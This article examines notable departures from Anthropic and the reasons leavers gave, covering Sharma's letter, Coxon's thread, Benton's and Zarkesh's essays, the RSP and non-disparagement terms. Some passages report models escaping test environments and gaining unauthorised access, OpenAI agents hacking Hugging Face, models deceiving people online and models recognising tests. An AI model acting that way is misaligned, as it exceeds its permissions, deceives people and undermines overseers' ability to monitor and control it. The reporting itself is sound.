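# Notable departures from Anthropic and the reasons leavers gave publicly

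## Anthropic's founding argument and what leavers are free to say

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. Like OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, it is a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Since then, a number of researchers and executives have left, and some have publicly explained what they thought of the pace of AI development, commercial pressure and the company's safety practice. Anthropic gives safety as its reason to exist, so a complaint from a former insider bears on the case for having the company at all. In November 2026, days after Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a firm that was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped to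 create it.

### Why the founders left OpenAI and built a rival

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was previously OpenAI's vice-president of research. His sister Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, was OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy. The investment site inter.capital lists the other five founders as Chris Olah, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown.

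Anthropic's founders are usually said to have left OpenAI over safety. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI*, Dario Amodei left partly because he thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety. Amodei has lately spoken of trust instead. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a Bloomberg interview of 17 June, he asked why anyone would argue with people when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them", as Business Today (2026) reported. The remark is a judgement about former colleagues, made more than five years after he left, and it includes no incident that an outsider could check.

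Anthropic's founders responded to worries about one frontier lab by starting another, an odd choice that the company at first defended as necessary for safety research. In March 2023 it wrote that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so safety researchers need access to such models. It admitted that this research could hasten the release of dangerous technology. Anthropic had initially acted on that worry by not releasing a version of Claude it trained in the spring of 2022 because, as Singh recounts in *Anthropic*, the founders feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway.

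Amodei's other argument, which he calls the "race to the top", is about influence. In theory, if one developer showed that it could sell a competitive model while keeping to strict safety rules, rivals would find it harder to explain why they had no such rules and would adopt similar ones. Eventually the rules would become industry practice or law. Amodei restated the idea in October 2026 in a long reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He added that a company has far more influence on its rivals when it is at the frontier. Much of the case for competing at the frontier depends on this claim, since a careful company could publish safety rules from fifth place.

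The best evidence for Anthropic's founding argument is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties safety measures to the rising capabilities of its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance institute GovAI, credits Anthropic with the first such framework, in September 2023, and counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Lawmakers in California and elsewhere have built on these frameworks. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* objects that shared regulatory pressure could explain the same convergence. The objection is reasonable, because the companies that followed Anthropic may all have been responding to the same legislators. A safety rule that rivals copied even though it cost them money and no law was in prospect would be much stronger evidence, but a count of frameworks cannot identify such cases.

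Staying at the frontier also takes a great deal of money, so the company always has a reason to earn more. Calvin's complaints included computing deals worth $500 billion, heavy internal spending on faster AI research, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei replied that Anthropic had lost business by putting strict biological safeguards on its models, delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and supporting SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled several of Calvin's items better and defended the others as ordinary business or needed flexibility. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Amodei had already admitted in February that the company struggled to balance safety with profits.

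Both lists describe Anthropic's conduct, while the founding argument depends on how that conduct affected what rivals did. A former employee can report whether a launch date overrode a safety concern, but can only guess, like everyone else, whether OpenAI or Google would have been more reckless without Anthropic.

Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, left talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic had committed not to advance the frontier. Some employees have since described that as a strategic preference at the time rather than a promise. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier.

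Anthropic's legal form reflects the same tension. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. Such a company must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, can elect a majority of the board. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, and employees receive a class of stock that carries votes only on limited questions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads these terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. On that reading, employees have some collective power when they side with the founders, but a single worried researcher has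 very little.

### The vocabulary of the debate

Leavers could have witnessed different things depending on the work they did. Pretraining researchers work on the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data, and they see how fast the models are improving. Alignment researchers try to get an AI system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. Safeguards researchers build measures that stop people from misusing a deployed model or stop the model from doing harm, and they see attempts at misuse. A safeguards researcher who talks about the pace of pretraining may be repeating what colleagues said.

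Three newer terms come up often in the statements of 2026. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Mowshowitz considers RSI Anthropic's core business plan, and reads the company's filing as a warning to investors that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve RSI. Pacing the frontier means slowing gains in AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor given access inside an AI company to judge its risks. Mowshowitz also reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

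Anthropic has issued nine versions of the RSP, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in July 2026. In the February 2026 rewrite, it dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals did. A leaver who accuses the company of breaking the policy, or praises the company for following it, has a particular version in mind.

### Confidentiality and shares

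Nearly everyone who leaves a frontier lab is still bound by a confidentiality agreement, which bars them from disclosing internal information. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) bars even outside reviewers of its risk reports from disclosing intellectual property, national security matters and details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, which suggests what the company guards. A former employee may therefore be free to call Anthropic reckless but not to publish the memo that persuaded them. Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter, for example, refers to documents that the public has not seen. Such a letter may be vague because the evidence is thin or because a contract limits what the writer can say, and readers can rarely tell which from the letter alone.

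Money has a less obvious influence. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, which employees come to own when the shares vest. A person who resigns normally keeps the vested shares and loses the rest, which is relevant to Jacob Coxon's case. The sums became very large when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put the combined holdings of roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of nearly $44 million each, though early joiners normally hold far more than recent ones.

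Most of those holders could not sell immediately. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) described billions of insiders' shares still under lock-up, a temporary ban on sales after a listing. The stock opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading and closed at $88.30 on Friday 20 November. A former employee who held 100,000 shares over that period would have lost about $2.3 million on paper.

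A leaver who still holds shares and attacks the company is speaking against their own financial interest. That counts somewhat in favour of their sincerity, but only somewhat, because one critic seldom moves the share price of so large a company. Praise from a shareholder and criticism from someone who has joined a competitor should both be discounted, because each serves the speaker's interest. Wealth also makes it easier to leave. On the morning of the listing, Palazzolo raised the possibility in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that newly rich staff would leave in large numbers. Someone who resigns after November 2026 may have both a principled reason to leave and the money to do so.

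### The 2024 dispute over non-disparagement

A non-disparagement agreement goes further than a confidentiality agreement by barring a person from criticising a company, even truthfully. The issue came up at Anthropic after it arose at OpenAI. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Willison (2024), described exit papers that forbade former OpenAI staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity.

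That summer Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a discussion forum that many AI safety researchers use, wrote on the site that Anthropic had done something similar. He was confident, based on private information he could not share, that the company had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and to keep the agreements secret. He later clarified that he meant at least one current or former employee, and said he knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested shares. A former employee who had left in June 2023 replied that nobody had offered him such terms. Current employees said they had signed nothing of the kind, but other commenters pointed out that OpenAI's current employees could have said the same, because OpenAI's clause was in the papers people received when they left.

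Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who was then in charge of the RSP, replied in the thread in July. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The company had come to think that this conflicted with its mission, he wrote, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

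The most contested phrase in the reply was McCandlish's regret that some past agreements had been "unclear" on whether signers could mention them. Habryka called this a straightforward lie, saying that the agreements he knew of plainly prohibited it. Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher, then confirmed that his own agreement had explicitly barred him from discussing its existence or terms. Anthropic had by then released him from all of it. In a second comment, McCandlish wrote that the company was not denying that it had offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. He said everyone could now disclose having signed one, though Anthropic would continue to honour its own obligations under others, such as mutual agreements.

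Habryka was right about the secrecy, and Anthropic's first reply was misleading, whether or not McCandlish knew what the papers contained. The money at stake differed a good deal between the two companies. Severance is usually a few weeks' or months' extra pay, often offered to people the company has dismissed, and someone who wants to keep the right to complain can turn it down, whereas OpenAI's staff stood to lose shares they had already earned. McCandlish did not say in the thread how many people had signed or whether those who resigned voluntarily had received the same papers.

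Anthropic has since added a commitment on non-disparagement clauses to the RSP. Under version 3.4, it may still offer agreements with such a clause, but the clause may not stop anyone from raising safety concerns about the company or disclosing that the clause exists. The commitment doesn't cover criticism on other subjects, so it would presumably protect a complaint that commercial deadlines rushed a safety test but might not protect one about how executives treat staff. It also doesn't loosen confidentiality. Staff can report breaches of the RSP anonymously through an internal channel, with a promise of protection from retaliation, so some objections may never become public.

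### How to read a leaver's statement

Most of what leavers say can be sorted into what they saw, what they infer or predict, and what they say they cannot disclose. The 2024 dispute contains an example of each. Nanda had seen his own contract. The commenters who supposed that secret terms were widespread were inferring from a few cases. Habryka said he was withholding his evidence, so for a time readers had only his word for it.

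Inside access makes people better witnesses to events but improves their forecasts much less. A researcher who says that AI may cause human extinction might be right, but anyone can weigh that claim using public arguments, and former colleagues who saw the same internal results often disagree. Claims that rest on undisclosed material are harder to assess. Nanda's confirmation shows that they sometimes turn out to be true, but he could give it only because Anthropic had released him. Without such a release, it helps if leavers are specific about what they are withholding, because another insider can then confirm or deny it.

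Dates matter for the same reason. Leavers could have witnessed events inside Anthropic only up to their last working day, so someone who left in January 2026 did not see it operate under the rewritten RSP. The announcement may come weeks later, after public events that have influenced it, and the leaver may by then have a new job. Press reports come later still and blur the dates of departure and announcement. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, quotes "I resigned from Anthropic today" from Coxon's post on X, but calls him "recently departed" and places the post on a Monday, which was 7 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, date the post to 9 September. X encodes the posting time in each post's ID, and the ID in their link corresponds to 00:04 UTC on 9 September, which was late afternoon on 8 September in San Francisco.

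## Resignation statements: Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, and Jacob Coxon left in September. Each posted his reasons on X the day he left. Sharma posted a letter he had written to his colleagues, who presumably knew about the internal disputes he alluded to. Coxon wrote for the public and for researchers still working at the labs.

### Sharma's letter

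Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma joined Anthropic in 2023 and led its safeguards research team from the team's creation in early 2025. His last day was 9 February 2026. He posted his resignation letter on X before going to work that morning and reprinted it on Substack later that week in *Why I Left Anthropic*, under the name mrinank.

Much of the letter is warm. Sharma thanked his colleagues for their kindness, brilliance and willingness to make difficult decisions, and wrote that he had achieved what he wanted at the company. He had studied the causes of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. He had also developed and deployed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and written one of the first AI safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He was especially proud of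 his recent work on "internal transparency mechanisms", meant to help the company live up to its values, and of a final project on how AI assistants could "make us less human".

Explaining why he was leaving, Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" from "a whole series of interconnected crises" as well as from AI and bioweapons. In a footnote, he added that some people call this the "poly-crisis", underpinned by a "meta-crisis", and recommended *First Principles and First Values* by David J. Temple on the subject. He thought humanity's wisdom would have to grow as fast as its power to affect the world. He gave no date or probability for a catastrophe and did not describe how one would happen.

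Sharma's criticism of Anthropic takes up part of one sentence. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, in wider society and in the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He was describing what he had seen firsthand, but he did not say whether the pressures came from commercial deadlines, rival labs, government customers or something else, or whether Anthropic gave in to them.

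In a second footnote, Sharma wrote that he had covered the matter in more detail in two internal documents. He had called one of them *Planning for Ambiguous and High-Risk Worlds*. The title of the other, *Strengthening our safety mission via internal transparency and accountability*, suggests he thought Anthropic's internal accountability needed strengthening, though a title is weak evidence. He said he would like to share both documents but that confidentiality agreements prevented him. Naming them at least made his claim checkable. Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise on risk from the RSP in the same month, but Sharma did not mention the policy in his letter, so connecting the two events is guesswork.

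Sharma wrote that he did not know what he would do next. He hoped to explore a poetry degree, devote himself to "the practice of courageous speech", and do more facilitation, coaching and community building. He also wanted to write in a way that treats "poetic truth" as the equal of scientific truth.

### How the press read Sharma

Several outlets overstated Sharma's role. He led one research team, but Business Today (2026) called him Anthropic's head of AI safety in its headline, PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* gave him a similar title, and Elliott, writing for the British radio station LBC, called him an "AI safety boss". The bigger title makes his letter look like a verdict on the whole company's safety work from the person in charge of it.

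Reporters also put Sharma's resignation in a commercial context. Elliott noted that he had quit a week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and Business Today related his exit to the company's change from a "safety-first" laboratory into a business seeking a $350 billion valuation. Both facts are relevant to the pressures he might have meant, but his letter mentions neither and doesn't complain about any Claude model. The American Bazaar took him to be insinuating that Anthropic's practice differed from its public words on safety. His sentence about values can be read that way, but the reading is selective because Sharma also applied the sentence to himself and to society at large.

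Other writers complained that the letter was too vague to mean much. Gizmodo called the threat it described "vague and mostly undefined" and noted that the subtitle of the book Sharma recommended promises a set of propositions on "CosmoErotic Humanism". The complaint is fair where Sharma wrote about the state of the world, since no contract stopped him from being clear. It is less fair where he wrote about Anthropic, because he had agreed not to disclose the documents he was withholding. Even so, he could probably have said in general terms whether the company was setting aside its values because of money, speed or something else.

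In his Substack note, Sharma wrote that he had not expected so many people to read his letter, or podcasts and news programmes to invite him on, and that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly. He said he was entering "a period of silence" to rest and reflect, and that readers would hear from him soon. He did not correct any of the press coverage or add any detail about Anthropic.

### Coxon's thread

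Coxon, 27, posted seven messages on Tuesday 8 September, US time. He wrote that he had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and that "Neither company is acting responsibly". He said they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and RSI would produce the self-improving kind. The next day, Coxon told CNN that today's models frightened him less than the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent (Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026).

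In the thread, Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. The blogger paddo (2026) observed in *I Agree With Jacob* that this reasoning is Anthropic's founding argument, stated by someone who was leaving because of it. The criticism is more awkward for Anthropic than for OpenAI. A company can teach its staff to take a danger more seriously, but on Coxon's account Anthropic's staff already do, and are going faster because of it.

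He also reported what he had heard in private, without naming anyone. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press "express fear privately".

According to paddo, Coxon objected in his fifth post to anyone launching the final stage of AI development "from a private company's Slack", and said in his sixth that a solution might need "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He also asked lab researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind", and urged them to "call for different conditions". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, described this as a call for employees to follow Coxon's lead. But Coxon asked for something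 milder, since a researcher can demand different conditions without resigning.

Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's audience had passed 100 million overnight. By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views by paddo's count, compared with about a million for Sharma's. Coxon's timing helped, because OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thought an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face had given the public a tangible example of AI going rogue.

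### What Coxon saw at Anthropic

The day after the thread, Coxon gave an interview that considerably narrows his charge. He said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. Employees must stay for six months before any shares vest, so he left without owning any. He still has equity in OpenAI.

"I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", Coxon told Axios. Anthropic was already preparing to list on the stock market, so leaving when he did probably cost him a good deal of money, which is decent evidence that he means what he says. His OpenAI shares could in principle give him a reason to damage a competitor, but he also accused OpenAI at the same time. His short stay at Anthropic is a bigger limitation, since he spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI and was not at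 Anthropic when it rewrote the RSP in February.

Coxon also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company that feels it must race will end up having to "cut corners" or "skip steps in the oversight process". A pretraining researcher with four months' service might not have seen a rushed safety test, so his answer doesn't clear the company. Still, it shows that "Neither company is acting responsibly" is not a report of broken rules at Anthropic. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* fairly describes his view that the labs' safety work is real but not enough to withstand the pressure on it, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems.

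Two of Coxon's observations in the interview deserve more attention than the extinction warning received. He said that models which know they are being tested are "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, researchers learn less from the result about how it will behave in ordinary use. Other researchers can check his observation, and it supports his complaint that the models are becoming harder to monitor. He left because of that difficulty combined with the pressure to win.

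Coxon also said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" among staff, which could help to justify pushing ahead. Anthropic's case for competing at the frontier depends on how reckless its rivals would be without it. If employees routinely overestimate their rivals' recklessness, they will accept risks that a more accurate view would not justify. Coxon hedged the remark heavily and gave no example, but he was describing colleagues he had worked with, and an embedded evaluator could look for the same paranoia.

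### Testing the forecasts

Coxon saw no compromise at Anthropic, so his case against the company depends on his predictions. His prediction about cut corners is the easier one to test. Corner-cutting would have a plausible cause, and a skipped oversight step would be a definite event that an insider could document. However, he set no date and did not say how serious a lapse would have to be to prove him right.

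The record when he left was mixed. Huamani reported that both companies had paused some evaluations after the summer's incidents while they added monitoring, and that Anthropic had promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Nolan reported that both had also taken steps to pause training, but that OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. A company loses fairly little by pausing when both leading companies are embarrassed at the same time. A better test of Coxon's prediction would come when a competitor released a stronger model while Anthropic still had to finish a safety evaluation before responding.

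The extinction warning is much harder to test. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, an essay on science communication, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) asks forecasters to define the event, state their assumptions and explain which observations would change their minds. Extinction by 2030 would require more than dangerous capabilities by that date. Someone would also have to deploy the systems, which would then have to defeat the safeguards and kill everyone. Each step needs its own argument. Coxon's third post gives an event and a date but no probability or steps. As Davila Montenegro stresses, he also wrote "could", so humanity's survival into 2031 would not prove him wrong.

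Read closely, though, the third post is a claim about what AI researchers believe, and that can be checked by asking them.

### Anthropic's staff reply

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within an hour and a half, judging by the timestamps on the posts Zeteo reproduced. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the probability above 10% within the next decade. That period runs to 2036, so he confirmed the belief but not Coxon's deadline. The Next Web cautioned that this was a personal estimate of an unprecedented event, not a measurement, and that many serious researchers put the risk far lower. However, Hubinger is not an outlier. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and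 10% when the question specified humans losing control of advanced AI.

Hubinger also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was "not clearly on track" to get one. This remark is more informative than his forecast of extinction, which is one expert's opinion on a question nobody can settle. He was writing as the person responsible for Anthropic's alignment research, which he sees every day at work, and the admission does not obviously benefit him or his employer.

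Samuel Marks, who leads another oversight team at Anthropic, described the problem at greater length in a personal capacity. He wrote that developers have methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but none that can robustly align them. Insofar as there was a plan, he wrote, it was to make AI systems good enough at alignment training that they could align their successors better than people can align today's models. On that description, each generation of AI would do part of the research on the next. This is close to the process Coxon fears. If only stronger models can do the work, a ban on capability gains would also hold back safety research.

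Marks also backed Coxon's report of private fears, writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said developers carry on because of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing less responsible companies. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, supported Coxon's account too. Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, called his fears "a common sentiment amongst my peers" in a post that Zeteo reprinted. Drake Thomas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, rejected the suspicion that the warnings were marketing and wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival.

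These replies show that some well-placed people at Anthropic sincerely hold the belief, but not how common it is, since people who agreed with Coxon had more reason to post than people who did not. A July letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development has wider support. According to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees across frontier labs signed it, though someone could sign it without expecting extinction.

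Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, dismissed Coxon's warning as "absolutely preposterous" and blamed the atmosphere inside the labs. Hamiel has a reasonable point about the atmosphere. People who work together, read the same essays and see the same test results are likely to arrive at similar estimates, so agreement among five of them is much weaker evidence than five independent judgements, though that doesn't make them wrong. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was more shocked by the staff's replies than by the resignation. If Hubinger's estimate is right, the obvious question is why he still works there. Marks answered that he hopes his safety research will make such outcomes less likely.

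### Proof, remedies and Amodei's response

Journalists wanted specifics. The technology reporter Taylor Lorenz, whom Forlini quotes, accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without "actual proof and receipts" of negligence that someone could correct. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic", because he had revealed nothing that was not already public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but said that members of Congress needed to know about them.

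Krietzberg was right that "whistleblower" is the wrong word for Coxon. Coxon said in his interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, which explains why he offered none of the evidence about the company that Lorenz wanted. He worked for much longer at OpenAI, but he gave no example to support his complaint about staff attitudes there.

Coxon proposed a drastic remedy, a temporary ban on improving model capabilities, so Forlini's objection that he offered none is only partly correct. He did not explain how the ban would work, including who would impose it, how inspectors would detect a breach, how long it would last and how it would bind developers in China. Forlini wrote that he suggested no legislation and left the public with nothing to do, but she gave him credit for forgoing his Anthropic shares and for making it easier for other researchers to speak.

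*Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) raised another objection, asking whether he could have done more good by voicing his concerns inside the company. Coxon was a pretraining researcher four months into the job and had little power to change Anthropic's strategy, so he probably gave up less influence than the question implies. But Hubinger and Marks said much the same in public and kept their jobs, so he may not have needed to resign to speak, though resigning did bring his concerns a far larger audience.

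According to paddo, Anthropic's only official response was a statement to CBS about having "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Dario Amodei went further in an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which raised the danger of RSI, "including at Anthropic". The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), published the same day, quotes him as saying "We need to slow down".

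Coxon and Amodei agreed about the danger but disagreed about what to do. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban on capability gains, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Coxon also wanted the decision taken out of private hands, while paddo read Amodei's essay as leaving Anthropic to set its own pace, with outside evaluators invited to watch. paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", a harsh verdict only one day after the essay appeared. Evaluators with real access could catch the skipped oversight steps that Coxon predicted, but they could not stop Anthropic from racing, which Coxon had called irresponsible.

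## Essays written after leaving: Joe Benton and Shaya Zarkesh

Joe Benton and Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic around the end of August 2026. Benton published his reasons two weeks later and Zarkesh published his after three months. Benton wrote mainly about the industry, while Zarkesh wrote about how people at Anthropic reason and why he had come to doubt the argument for founding the company.

### When Benton left, and what he said first

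Benton managed Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), dated 11 September, Benton wrote that he had left "two weeks ago", which means about 28 August. He announced his departure in an X post whose ID corresponds to 2 September, six days before Jacob Coxon's resignation thread.

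Some reports wrongly said that Benton left after Coxon. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) placed the departures of Benton and Josh Engels, a safety researcher at Google, "days after" Coxon's. Benton had already left when he backed Coxon's account on X. The mistake makes his exit look like part of a walkout that Coxon started. Coxon's resignation did prompt Benton's essay. He had planned to explain his decision at some point, and wrote that the resignation "made me want to say more now".

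In his first, much friendlier post, he wrote that Anthropic had been "great to me" and that he was leaving for more impactful work. Nine days later he wrote that humanity might not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any person. The two statements are compatible, since someone can like an employer and still think the whole industry is dangerous, and he wrote in the essay that the problem was "not about one particular company". But anyone who had read only the first post would have taken it for an ordinary change of job, so a polite farewell is weak evidence that the person leaving is content with the company's safety practice.

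### Competition, underinvestment and luck

Benton's main claim is that competition pushes every frontier lab to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. In the essay, he infers this from the labs' incentives and cites no budget, staffing figure or cancelled test to support it. He was well placed to make that inference because he managed a safety team. He presumably knew what the team had asked for and not received, but he may not have been free to say.

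He wrote that many of his colleagues were "terrified by the risks of the systems they are building" and felt trapped, because if they stopped, less conscientious people would take their places, and if they carried on, they might take part in enormous harm.

Benton cited public incidents as evidence of danger. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had tricked people on the internet. He thought it "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test, and one incident involved a misconfigured test environment from an outside firm. The missing safeguards make the incidents a poor guide to how Claude behaves with ordinary customers,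 but the misconfiguration supports Benton's point about luck, because a company that learns of a faulty barrier from its model's behaviour has little control over how bad the result will be.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic responded by pausing training of unreleased models for several weeks. Axios added that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, gave pretraining researchers safeguards and security tasks, and required each team to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. This response came before Benton published, and it shows that Anthropic could put safety first after an embarrassment. It doesn't refute him, since a company that had underinvested in this work would need this kind of emergency transfer.

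### Benton's remedies and his new employer

Benton's goal was more modest than Coxon's temporary ban on capability gains. He thought that holding AI progress at its current pace, instead of letting it accelerate, "could be a win". He was optimistic that engineers could build the technical means to do this, but he saw a lack of political will and of legal protection for companies, which could face antitrust liability if they agreed to restrain themselves together.

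He argued that political will is unlikely while nobody outside the labs can see what is happening in them, and that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He therefore asked for more disclosure about capability gains and progress towards recursive self-improvement, and for stricter reporting of incidents and near-misses. He also wanted companies to produce safety frameworks that meet a minimum standard, with independent assessors checking that they do.

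Benton was about to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, so he was recommending the kind of work he would soon be paid to do. This may have biased him, though taking the job was also consistent with his argument. The day after his essay appeared, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators the same kind of access as employees and named METR as an example. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive this access.

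Gyges (2026) had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will, and METR's people are too close to the people they assess. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Hiring a former Anthropic team manager adds another such tie, but it also gives METR expertise that it could hardly get elsewhere.

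METR's first results from inside Anthropic support both sides. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but concluded that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. A captured assessor would probably have avoided disagreeing publicly with its host on a point that matters. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers. The public got METR's conclusions but little of the evidence needed to check them, which falls well short of the visibility Benton wanted.

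### Zarkesh's argument

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024. He first worked on computer use (training models to operate a computer) and later led a team that built internal research infrastructure. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) wrote that he left partly because he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed". The letter is dated 26 November, with an update dated 1 December. The later date is more useful because he credits the company with delaying a pretraining run that Amodei revealed only on 30 November.

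He wrote that Anthropic selects for altruistic people and that he is confident Amodei cares immensely about the world. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, then keeping it ahead looks altruistic. Any decision that might lose it the lead must therefore clear a high bar, and it becomes easier to justify compromising on a safety principle to stay at the frontier. He wrote that this bar "gradually disturbed" him.

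So far the argument resembles Coxon's, but Zarkesh adds that this reasoning also affects Anthropic's opinion of everyone else. The company justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead. This gives it a standing reason to think badly of them, especially of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, because a more charitable view would weaken its own case for speed. Cooperation then gets harder, because any agreement to slow down will involve judgement calls, and each lab will have to trust the others to keep to the spirit of the agreement.

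Zarkesh applied the same reasoning to himself. He wrote that someone whose identity rests on doing good finds it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, and that he did not recognise the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left. Coxon, who worked on a different team, had also noticed what he called excessive paranoia about OpenAI among staff. The two accounts are similar but may not be independent, because Zarkesh could have read Coxon's interview before publishing.

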